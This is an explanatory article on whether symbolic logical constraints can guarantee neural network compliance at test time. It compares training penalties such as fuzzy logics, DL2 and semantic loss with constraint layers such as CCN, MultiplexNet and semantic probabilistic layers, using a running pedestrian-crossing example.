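# Can symbolic constraints guarantee that neural networks obey rules at test time?

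## Rules, outputs and what counts as a guarantee

Symbolic constraints are rules, written in logic or arithmetic, that state which outputs of a neural network are allowed. A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by fitting them to examples, not by writing instructions, so there is no line of code they can check to confirm that the network follows even a simple rule such as "a traffic light does not show red and green at once". Research on providing this assurance is part of neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines learned networks with explicit logic.

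High accuracy does not guarantee that a model obeys a rule. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, trained separate models to predict a patient's risk of diabetes within one year, within two years, and so on up to ten. A patient's ten-year risk cannot be lower than their five-year risk, but nothing in the training prevented the predicted risk from falling over longer periods, and for many patients it did. The type of model with the fewest violations was also the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

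### From probabilities to a prediction

Suppose a neural network has to describe one object seen by a self-driving car's camera. For each label on a fixed list ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "crossing the road"), the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the label applies. Several labels can apply at once. To turn the numbers into a yes-or-no description, the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5. Labels with numbers above the threshold count as present, and the rest count as absent.

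A network might score an object 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is "crossing, not a pedestrian, not a cyclist". This breaks a rule that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote for a set of driving videos: if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Propositional logic gives such rules an exact form. It treats each label as a statement that is true or false and joins statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). A label or its negation is a literal, and literals joined by "or" form a clause. An if-then statement fails only when its condition is true and its conclusion false, so the crossing rule is equivalent to the clause

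¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist

Any set of propositional rules can be written as clauses joined by "and". This form is called conjunctive normal form, and it is the input format for many logic solvers. Three labels allow eight combinations, and the clause excludes only the one the network produced. The other seven are admissible outputs, meaning they satisfy every rule in the set. The violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one rule.

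Whether an output is admissible depends on the threshold as well as the network. The same probabilities give "crossing, pedestrian" at a threshold of 0.42 and no label at 0.65, and neither output breaks this rule. If the three labels are independent, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.198. The network therefore assigns about 80% of its probability to admissible combinations, but it still predicts the forbidden one because no other single combination is as probable.

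An admissible output can still be wrong, as "crossing, pedestrian" is when the object is a cyclist. The rules also don't prescribe how people should behave. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so, and an accurate description must be possible when they don't.

### Penalties, training and test time

Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. An algorithm computes, for each weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats the process many thousands of times. To teach a rule this way, developers add a second term, a penalty that grows as the outputs break the rule. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, write the objective as

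risk + ρ × violation

Risk here is the expected error, violation is the expected probability that the network gives to forbidden outputs (0.198 for the object above), and ρ is the weight the developer gives to violation. With ρ at 0.5, cutting the violation by 0.1 can offset a rise in risk of at most 0.05, so training will keep a violation whenever removing it would raise risk by more than half the amount removed. A rule used in training this way is a soft constraint.

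After training, at test time (also called inference), the network runs on new inputs with fixed weights and without computing a loss. The penalty can then affect outputs only through the weights it helped shape during training. A hard constraint works at test time, through a mechanism that acts on every output regardless of the weights.

### Four strengths of assurance

"The network satisfies the rule" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

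The weakest claim is that the average violation on the training data is low. Every penalty method yields this figure as a by-product. It covers only the training inputs, and an average doesn't show which of them break the rule. At a threshold of 0.5, a prediction breaks the crossing rule when the probability of crossing is above 0.5 and the probabilities of the other two labels are each 0.5 or below. If the labels are independent, the forbidden combination then has a probability above 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. An average violation of only 0.01 could therefore include forbidden predictions for nearly 8% of the objects.

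A statistical bound reaches further, to new inputs from the same source. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of m inputs, every network in a given class satisfies

true violation ≤ measured violation + complexity term + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

The complexity term reflects how flexible the class of networks is. The m inputs need no labels, because checking a prediction against a rule doesn't require the right answer, so it is easy to tighten the bound by adding inputs. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.012. For one finished network tested on fresh inputs, the complexity term drops out. If 10,000 fresh predictions contain no violations, a standard calculation gives a true violation rate of at most about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million objects could still produce about 300 forbidden predictions, and the bound doesn't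 identify which ones.

The bound also stops holding when the source of the inputs changes, which researchers call distribution shift. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural solver from 2019, reached 98.3% accuracy on puzzles like those it had trained on, which start with 31 to 42 digits filled in. On puzzles that start with 17 to 34 digits, its accuracy fell to 3.2%, although the rules were the same. A newer network, AKOrN (2025), reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles with a large amount of extra computation. A drop as large as SATNet's is therefore avoidable, but AKOrN still got about one puzzle in ten wrong.

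Checking each output individually avoids relying on statistics. Accuracy describes a whole collection of outputs, so even an expected accuracy of 99.9% does not establish whether a particular output is valid. Kong and colleagues call this the "aggregate-instance gap". An external checker, a separate program that tests outputs before anything else uses them, can determine whether an output satisfies the crossing rule by reading three labels. Checking can be fast even when finding a solution is hard. Checking a completed Sudoku grid of side n takes a number of steps proportional to n², while solving the puzzle may require a search that grows exponentially.

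The check doesn't determine how to correct a violation. The car still needs a description of the object, and it could satisfy the rule with any one of three single-label changes, which are dropping "crossing", adding "pedestrian" or adding "cyclist". The rule gives no reason to prefer one of them. A checker also can't detect a violation on an input until that input arrives, so the network may turn out to have no usable answer when the car needs one.

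The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs in advance, and there are two ways to get one. One is to analyse a finished network mathematically, which is called neural network verification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes it as the only technique of its kind that can establish whether any input in a declared set would change a network's output, with a certificate rather than a test score. The certificate covers only that set. If the set contains every image that differs from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel, for example, the certificate doesn't apply to other photographs.

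The alternative is to build the network so that violations cannot occur. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that enforces affine constraints (linear equations and inequalities) and proves that the outputs obey them for every input. The proof is about the layer, so it holds whatever the weights are. Some proofs of this sort have conditions that are easy to miss. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by correcting the output step by step, and it guarantees that the output satisfies them to any chosen tolerance if certain regularity conditions hold.

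A checker can give the same coverage if every output has to pass it and the fallback for rejected outputs also satisfies the rule. The system as a whole then emits no violation on any input, though the network inside it may produce many. Neither approach guarantees that outputs are true. If a network labels a shadow as a crossing pedestrian, its output still satisfies the rule.

### Where the methods came from

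The idea is older than deep learning. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, trace it to KBANN, a 1989 system that built a small network from a set of rules and then adjusted it through training, often compromising the original rules. The modern line of enforcement starts in 2004 with Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*. They trained separate classifiers to recognise people, places and relations in sentences, without using the constraints. They introduced facts such as that "kill" relates two people only at decision time. They then used an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation over whole-number choices, to find the most probable set of labels that broke no constraint. In the crossing example, with independent labels, that procedure would return "crossing, pedestrian",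 which has a probability of 0.162, against 0.132 for each of the next-best admissible combinations.

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) moved the constraints into learning in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. They steered a model towards rules such as "every sentence contains a verb", but required the rules to hold only on average over the model's possible labellings, so a labelling without a verb could keep some probability. They noted that the learned parameters might fail the constraints on a test corpus, and suggested applying the constraints again at prediction. Hu (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, extended the approach to deep networks by transferring rules into the weights during training. In 2018 Xu and colleagues proposed the semantic loss, a penalty computed from the probability that an output satisfies the rule. Deng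 and colleagues had already built a network in 2014 that was guaranteed to respect hierarchies and exclusions among labels ("a shark is a fish", "a shark is not a trout"), but constraint layers, final layers that can emit only admissible outputs, became a line of research only from about 2020. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) lists several of these layers and observes that each covers a specific class of constraints.

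### The positions

In *GLUECons*, a benchmark that compares the methods, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023) accept that a training loss alone cannot guarantee compliance. They favour it because it can make a network much more consistent and spares the user from handling constraints at every prediction. The gain in consistency varies a great deal. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), networks trained with the semantic loss on the hardest tasks scored only between 0.21 and 0.42 for consistency with the rules, where 1 is full compliance.

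Figures like these are the argument for building the rules into the network. *Casper* (2026) notes that standard networks guarantee nothing about an individual prediction, and proposes a layer whose final labels satisfy the rules by construction. Advocates of such layers also object to corrections made after training, because a network trained without the constraints cannot adapt to them. Zhao and colleagues warn that the corrected output may be worse than necessary.

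Kong and colleagues want explicit symbolic checking or solving at test time when the rules are hard and can be written down, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. They grant that built-in layers are enough for many continuous constraints, and limit their argument to discrete problems such as Sudoku or route planning. They would change their minds if a purely neural system, with no checker and no built-in rules, kept its violation rate below 1% on a preregistered benchmark outside its training distribution. Anyone who expects larger models to make enforcement unnecessary is in effect predicting this result.

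The camps disagree about how useful a low violation rate is when an application can tolerate no violations, how much enforcement reduces accuracy and adds computing time, and whether people can write the rules that matter in a form a program can check. All of them also face the question of grounding, which is whether the symbol "pedestrian" in the rule still corresponds to pedestrians on the road once a network has learned to satisfy the rule.

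## The case for teaching rules through the training loss

Putting a rule in a network's training loss doesn't slow the network down at test time, and running it requires no solver, checker or list of rules. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a large class of neurosymbolic systems that work this way, using logic to push the network towards consistency while it also learns from examples. Supporters also argue that a rule can teach the network something its labelled examples don't contain. Correcting outputs at test time can't do this because it doesn't change the weights.

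### Turning a rule into a slope

A true-or-false rule doesn't show which small changes to the weights would help. At a threshold of 0.5, the object that scored 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist still breaks the crossing rule if its pedestrian score rises to 0.46. A relaxation replaces "true" and "false" with a numerical score that improves as the output gets closer to satisfying the rule.

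Many relaxations come from fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and treats "and", "or" and "not" as arithmetic operations. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compared a large collection of these operators, including the three families below. The last column applies each family to the crossing rule. The loss is 1 minus the degree of truth.

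| Logic | a and b | a or b | not a | Truth of the crossing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | 0.45 |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 − a | 0.802 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a | 1 |

The choice of family also determines how training changes the scores. Under Gödel logic, only the largest of the three terms counts, so training raises the pedestrian score and ignores the other two labels. Under product logic, training raises pedestrian and cyclist and lowers crossing, all at similar rates. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the terms add up to 1.25, which the formula caps at 1, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing, even though the prediction breaks the rule.

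Van Krieken and colleagues found many operators, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable for training. The combinations that worked best in their experiments no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compared such logics using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They examined shadow-lifting, the property that "a and b" becomes truer whenever either part does. Gödel logic lacks it because it computes "and" as a minimum. Since min(0.1, 0.2) equals min(0.1, 1.0), a network that improves the second part doesn't improve the result. They also cite a proof that no version of "and" can have shadow-lifting together with two ordinary properties: that "a and a" is as true as "a", and that the grouping of terms doesn't matter. Product logic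 lacks the first of these two.

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) built *DL2* around comparisons between numbers:

loss(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0)

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B)

loss(A or B) = loss(A) × loss(B)

DL2 turns a rule into a loss that is zero exactly when the rule holds. If a model puts a patient's five-year diabetes risk at 0.30 and the ten-year risk at 0.25, the rule "five-year risk ≤ ten-year risk" has a loss of 0.05. Training lowers the first number and raises the second until the loss reaches zero. DL2 has no operator for "not", so it rewrites "not (s ≤ t)" as "t < s". In longer rules, it moves each "not" inward until it applies only to comparisons, then rewrites those the same way.

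DL2 avoids some of the flat regions in fuzzy logic. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a rule that two values must both equal 1, with both starting at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz "and" has no slope there, while DL2 pushes both values upwards. But DL2 handles scale poorly because it measures only absolute differences, as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*. It treats 21,000 ≤ 20,000 as a violation a thousand times worse than 21 ≤ 20.

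### Semantic loss and weighted model counting

Fuzzy scores can also depend on how someone words a rule. "Pedestrian or not a pedestrian" is always true, but with a pedestrian score of 0.45 product logic gives it a truth of only 0.75. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, removed this dependence by returning to probability. They treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities and ask how likely a random draw of all the labels is to satisfy the rule. For a rule α and outputs p, the semantic loss is

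−log Σ<sub>x satisfies α</sub> [ Π<sub>i true in x</sub> pᵢ × Π<sub>i false in x</sub> (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of labels x that the rule allows, and the products give the probability of drawing that combination. The crossing rule is satisfied with probability 0.802, so its semantic loss is −log 0.802, or about 0.22.

Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of axioms and prove that only this function and its constant multiples satisfy them all. Under these axioms, a stricter rule never has a lower loss, and two wordings of the same rule have the same loss. For a rule that fixes a single label, the semantic loss is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning from labelled examples, so an ordinary label is a very simple rule. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies the same observation to language models, whose usual training minimises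 the semantic loss of a rule that joins all the words or word fragments that occurred with "and".

Computing the sum is the difficult part. Logicians call it weighted model counting, where a "model" is a combination of labels that satisfies the rule and its weight is its probability. The crossing rule has seven models. Each extra label doubles the number of combinations, and with 40 labels there are more than a trillion. Finding one model can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Adding up the weights of all the models is #P-hard, the equivalent of NP-hard for counting problems, and the sum has to be computed thousands of times during training.

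The usual remedy is to rewrite the rule once, before training, as a circuit that makes the sum easy. An object satisfies the crossing rule if it is not crossing, or if it is crossing and is either a pedestrian or a non-pedestrian cyclist. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication gives

0.40 + 0.60 × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.40) = 0.802

The arithmetic is correct because the alternatives joined by "or" cannot both be true, so nothing is counted twice, and the parts joined by "and" have no labels in common. Once the circuit exists, computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For the rule "exactly one of n labels", the circuit reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. For some other rules, building an exact circuit is itself a hard problem.

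A developer can stop building the circuit early and accept a partial sum. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2026), in the AIhub article *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits*, warn that a partial circuit can estimate the probability well but still give the wrong slopes, sometimes pushing a score in the wrong direction. They add a second circuit that bounds the probability from above, which limits the error in the slopes. Their experiments fitted the parameters of Bayesian networks, a type of probabilistic model, and they leave tests on full systems with neural networks to future work.

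### What a rule can teach

A rule can provide feedback on examples that nobody has labelled. Van Krieken and colleagues describe a network that is 90% confident that one object in an unlabelled picture is a chair and 95% confident that a second object is part of it. The network is 50% confident that the second object is a cushion and 10% confident that it is an armrest. Given the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest, a sensible correction is to raise the network's confidence that the object is a cushion.

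Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on standard image collections, using only the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. On pictures of clothing, also with 100 labels, accuracy rose from 69.45% to 86.74%. The benefit disappeared when every image had a label. The rule also explains only part of the gain on digits. A simpler penalty that rewards confident predictions, with no rule in it, achieved about nine-tenths of that gain, reaching 96.27%.

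Fischer and colleagues trained a network to estimate distances from a starting point in 15-node graphs without showing it any correct answers. The loss contained only facts about distance, such as that the starting point is at distance 0 and that neighbouring nodes differ by at most 1. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the right answers and 0.668 for always guessing 1. Few tasks have rules that determine the answer this closely.

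A penalty can also work for rules that are only usually right. If a rule excludes the correct label for 2% of inputs, strict enforcement guarantees an error on all of them. In the objective "risk + ρ × violation" with ρ at 0.5, the correct but forbidden answer adds 0.5, while a wrong but admissible answer adds 1. Training on labelled examples therefore favours the correct answer, provided the network can distinguish the exceptions from other inputs. Someone who is unsure of a rule can lower ρ.

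The most general argument for penalising rule violations in the training loss is that it can reduce the gap between training error and test error. A flexible class of networks contains many that fit the training examples by luck and do worse on new inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that a penalty reduces the set of networks that training can select. The network that minimises their objective has an average violation at most 1/ρ above the lowest the class can achieve, where ρ is the weight on the penalty, so with ρ at 10 the excess is at most 0.1. This excludes networks with higher average violations, which can be identified using only unlabelled inputs.

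Their Theorem 3.6 turns this into a bound on the trained network's test error. The bound starts from the lowest error any network in the class can achieve. It adds a term for the flexibility of the networks that remain, which shrinks as ρ grows, and terms for the limited number of examples. It also adds a bias term, equal to ρ times the difference in violation between the most accurate network and the one that violates the rules least. If these are the same network, the bias term is zero and the penalty doesn't bias the choice of network. Otherwise, a larger ρ reduces the flexibility term but increases the bias term.

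How much a rule in the training loss helps depends on how many networks it excludes. Wang and colleagues consider a linear classifier with a rule that forbids one label. With ten labels, the rule lowers their bound on the classifier's flexibility by less than 3%. A rule that few networks satisfy by accident should help more.

### The best results

Flinkow and colleagues single out two results from the original DL2 experiments. One used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a rule that the network should score an image of a car higher for "truck" than for "dog". Constraint accuracy, the share of cases in which the rule held, rose from 93.67% to 99.68%. The other used Fashion-MNIST, the clothing pictures, and a Lipschitz rule, under which the outputs for two images may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the images. Constraint accuracy rose from 5.62% to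 99.78%.

Both are training-set constraints, which relate images in the training data to each other and don't apply to any other images. Fischer and colleagues also trained with global constraints, which must hold throughout a small neighbourhood of each image or along the line between two images. To train with global constraints, one algorithm searches for inputs that break the rule while another adjusts the weights to correct the violations.

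| Rule and data | Where the rule applies | Constraint accuracy (%) | Prediction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car closer to truck than dog, CIFAR-10 | Sampled images | 93.67 → 99.68 | 91.69 → 91.91 |
| Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | Sampled pairs | 5.62 → 99.78 | 92.66 → 89.08 |
| Car closer to truck than dog, CIFAR-10 | Neighbourhoods | 50.47 → 99.42 | 91.89 → 88.99 |
| Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | Neighbourhoods | 0.00 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 |
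| Outputs change evenly between two images, Fashion-MNIST | Lines between images | 21.24 → 53.16 | 88.58 → 87.77 |

The car rule on sampled images left little room for improvement, since ordinary training had already taught the network most of it. The Lipschitz results are more impressive, although the neighbourhood version lowered prediction accuracy by more than 11 points. The neighbourhood figures also depend on the search used, since a stronger one might find violations that it missed. Training-set constraints roughly doubled the time per pass through the training data, and global constraints multiplied it by about ten.

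The gap between accuracy on individual outputs and consistency with a rule is largest when the rule ties many outputs together. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest path across a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. With ordinary training, the network got 85.91% of the individual connections right, but only 6.99% of its outputs were valid paths between the right points. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths to 69.89% and the share of completely correct answers from 5.62% to 28.51%, while accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, to 83.14%. In a second task, predicting how people rank types of sushi, it raised the share of valid rankings from 2.72% to 55.28%.

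Recent results follow the same pattern. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* used language models to write rules, then trained networks on them with semantic loss. Where the written rules were logically equivalent to the intended ones, the average change in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, was between 0 and 0.02. On Sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. However, a network can satisfy a rule without learning the task. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a network trained with semantic loss satisfied a rule about rotated digits 100% of the time but did not learn which digit it was seeing.

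*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for violations to whole regions of possible inputs, including regions with no training examples. This suits controllers, whose inputs have physical units. An aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example, should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously near, but the rule lets it choose which way to turn. The paper tests the method on digits and on a controller for a gliding drone, and presents it as preparation for formal verification, because a proof that a network obeys a rule can succeed only if the network does obey it.

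### Multipliers instead of a fixed weight

These methods need a weight for the penalty, and finding a good one is laborious. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights for each combination of data, rule and logic, which they say takes too much computation for real applications. Short trial runs didn't reliably predict the best weight for a full run, and a badly chosen weight could make a normally poor logic outperform a good one.

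Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default for a requirement that is not negotiable. They want the developer to state the level that the network must reach, such as an average violation of at most ε, and let training find the weight. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which changes after each training step:

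λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violation − ε))

Here η is a step size. While the violation is above ε, λ rises, which increases the penalty for breaking the rule. Once the violation falls below ε, λ shrinks and accuracy gets more relative weight in the loss. With ε at 0.01 and η at 1, an average violation of 0.198 adds 0.188 to λ. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes this alternation between updating the weights and the multipliers as the standard scheme in constrained deep learning.

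Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin x equals ε, but no value of the weight c makes that point the minimum of cos x + c × sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x as large as possible. Their version with multipliers found the right answer at every level they tried, although it needed a damping term to stop the multiplier λ from oscillating.

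They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the closest fixed weight, which overshot. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment mainly shows that the step size is much easier to choose. The multipliers added about 5% to the training time in this task and under 2% in another.

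Work on image restoration provides similar evidence. In *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a large fixed penalty slowed early learning of the main task, and adjustable multipliers largely avoided the slowdown.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable than penalty weights do. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, while outsiders can check whether a network meets a stated limit of 1% and can see if that limit is changed to 2%. They concede that a network can meet the limit on its training data and miss it on new inputs, but say that fixed penalties have the same problem. They would keep penalties for preferences that can reasonably give way to other goals. When a requirement applies to the network's outputs and the set of allowed outputs has a convenient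 mathematical structure, they recommend enforcing it directly, for example with a constraint layer.

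## The case for building logical rules into the output layer

Constraint layers can emit only admissible outputs. Their advocates argue, and supporters of penalties concede, that training can make violations rare but can't exclude them. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes penalties as unsuitable for safety-critical uses where every output has to comply, such as keeping a robotic arm below a dangerous speed.

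Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, compare constraint layers with the usual ways of certifying a network. Verifying a finished network scales poorly, and testing can't show that a network always obeys a rule. A constraint layer avoids both problems because the proof that the rules hold only has to cover the layer, not the network underneath. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect writing down requirements to become a standard step in developing machine learning models, as it is for other software.

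A constraint layer and a checker with an admissible fallback both guarantee that the output obeys the rules for every input. But a fixed fallback ignores what the network computed about the input, while a constraint layer uses the network's scores to select an admissible answer. The layer can also be used during training.

### Layers for if-then rules

The simplest rules describe hierarchies. The stomach is part of the gastrointestinal system, so a medical image with the label "stomach" must also have the label "gastrointestinal system". AWX, a network from 2018, predicted only the most specific labels and inferred the general ones. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz let the network score every label, then replace each score with the highest score found among the label and its subclasses:

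output(A) = max of h(B), where B is A or any subclass of A

Here h(B) is the network's own score for B. If the network gives stomach 0.7 and gastrointestinal system 0.4, the layer raises the second score to 0.7. A general label then never scores below a specific one, so no threshold can include "stomach" and exclude "gastrointestinal system".

Training through this layer needs a modified loss. Suppose an image shows a part of the gastrointestinal system other than the stomach, and the network gives stomach 0.3 and gastrointestinal system 0.1. The layer raises the gastrointestinal output to 0.3 by copying the stomach score. The standard loss falls as the gastrointestinal output rises, so training raises the stomach score, which is already too high, and leaves the network's own gastrointestinal score unchanged. The problem grows with the number of general labels that copy the same score. With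 ten, the standard loss lowers a mistaken specific score only if that score is already above about 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that a general label uses a specific label's score only when the specific label is correct. They prove that training then never pushes a score in the wrong direction.

An experiment with points on a plane illustrates the benefit. The specific class was one rectangle, and the general class was that rectangle together with a larger one. When the small rectangle lay inside the large one, the network with the rule built into its output layer learned the general class as a single shape. When the two were apart, it used the specific class's score as the general class's score for every point in the small rectangle, and when they partly overlapped, it did so for 85% of those points. Networks that applied the rule only as a correction after training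 did well in some arrangements and badly in others. On 20 real hierarchical data sets, the layer with its modified loss outperformed earlier models.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz then extend the approach to rules with several conditions, some of them negative. One example is that an image showing the abdomen, but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, shows the lower abdomen. They call the result a coherent-by-construction network, or CCN. Its layer takes the minimum for "and" and 1 minus the score for "not", and it raises the score of the conclusion to at least the result. The crossing rule fits this form as "if crossing and not a pedestrian, then a cyclist". For the object that scored 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist, the layer computes

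cyclist = max(0.40, min(0.60, 1 − 0.45)) = 0.55

and the prediction becomes "crossing, cyclist". The developer could equally write "if crossing and not a cyclist, then a pedestrian". The layer would then raise pedestrian to 0.60 and predict "crossing, pedestrian". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but they produce different descriptions of the same object.

The developer can't supply both wordings, because each would need the final score of the label that the other is still computing. If the layer applied both to the network's original scores, it would add both labels when one is enough. CCN therefore accepts only stratified rules, meaning that the layer can finish computing a label before any rule uses its negation. For such rules, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the output keeps every label the network predicted and adds only labels that the rules require. The computation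 takes time proportional to the number of rules. On 16 data sets with such rules, CCN outperformed standard models whose outputs the researchers corrected afterwards.

Because this layer only adds labels, it can't enforce a pure prohibition such as "a traffic light does not show red and green at once". If the network predicts both colours, the layer can't remove one.

### One branch for each way to obey

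MultiplexNet can handle prohibitions and rules about numbers. It needs the rules in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". Its output layer has one branch for each alternative, which converts the network's raw output into a value that satisfies that alternative.

Hoernle and colleagues give the example of a number x that must be at least 2 or at most −2. With z as the raw output and g as a function that is never negative, the two branches are

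x = g(z) + 2

x = −g(−z) − 2

In the experiments, g is the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ). For z = 1, the branches give 3.31 and −2.31, and neither branch can break the rule for any value of z. To choose between branches, the layer computes the loss for each one during training and learns a probability for each, so branches that fit the data gain weight.

The rules can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", as in "x + y is at least 5 and z is below 5". Semantic loss, by contrast, accepts only true-or-false labels. A standard logic solver can convert the rules into the required form.

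Hoernle and colleagues tested the layer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups. Maples and oaks, for example, belong to the group "trees". The rule required the network to give one group at least a set probability, such as 95%.

| Method | Rule satisfied (%) | Group accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.8 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
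| DL2 penalty | 85.8 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| Two-stage network designed by hand | 100 | 84.7 | 71.2 |
| MultiplexNet | 100 | 85.4 | 74.4 |

The penalty barely improved on ordinary training, while MultiplexNet satisfied the rule every time with little loss of class accuracy. However, the rule requires confidence in some group, whether or not it is the right one, so MultiplexNet was also confident about the roughly 15% of images it put in the wrong group.

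The layer can also provide feedback without labels, which supporters of penalties count as an advantage of their own approach. Hoernle and colleagues trained a network on sets of four handwritten digits in which the first two added up to the two-digit number formed by the last two. They gave it no labels, only 100 branches, one for each possible sum. On new images, the network identified 97.5% of the digits correctly. That figure is an average over the best five runs, because the result depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

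The number of branches can grow quickly. Twenty independent rules with two alternatives each produce more than a million combinations when written as one list. Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that the network would have to learn to choose among all of them.

### Removing the forbidden probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, don't need a list of alternatives. Their layer starts with a probability for every combination of labels, sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest:

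p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability the network gives to combination y for input x. The indicator c(x, y) is 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise. The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of q × c over all combinations, so the new probabilities add to 1. In the crossing example, with independent labels, Z is 0.802.

| Combination | Network's probability | After the layer |
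|---|---|---|
| Crossing only | 0.198 | 0 |
| Crossing, pedestrian | 0.162 | 0.202 |
| Crossing, cyclist | 0.132 | 0.165 |
| No labels | 0.132 | 0.165 |
| Crossing, pedestrian, cyclist | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| Cyclist only | 0.088 | 0.110 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist | 0.072 | 0.090 |

Once the layer removes the forbidden combination, "crossing, pedestrian" has the highest probability, at about 0.20. Dividing by 0.802 doesn't change the order of the remaining combinations, so Roth and Yih's 2004 method would select the same answer from these scores.

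Unlike their method, the layer also takes part in training. If the object is a crossing pedestrian, the loss is −log 0.202, or 1.60, with the layer and −log 0.162, or 1.82, without it. The difference of 0.22 is the semantic loss of the crossing rule. A penalty adds this amount to the loss, while the layer in effect subtracts it, because the layer removes the probability of forbidden outputs. Training with the layer therefore puts less pressure on the network to learn the rule, so a developer who later removes the layer shouldn't expect the network to obey it.

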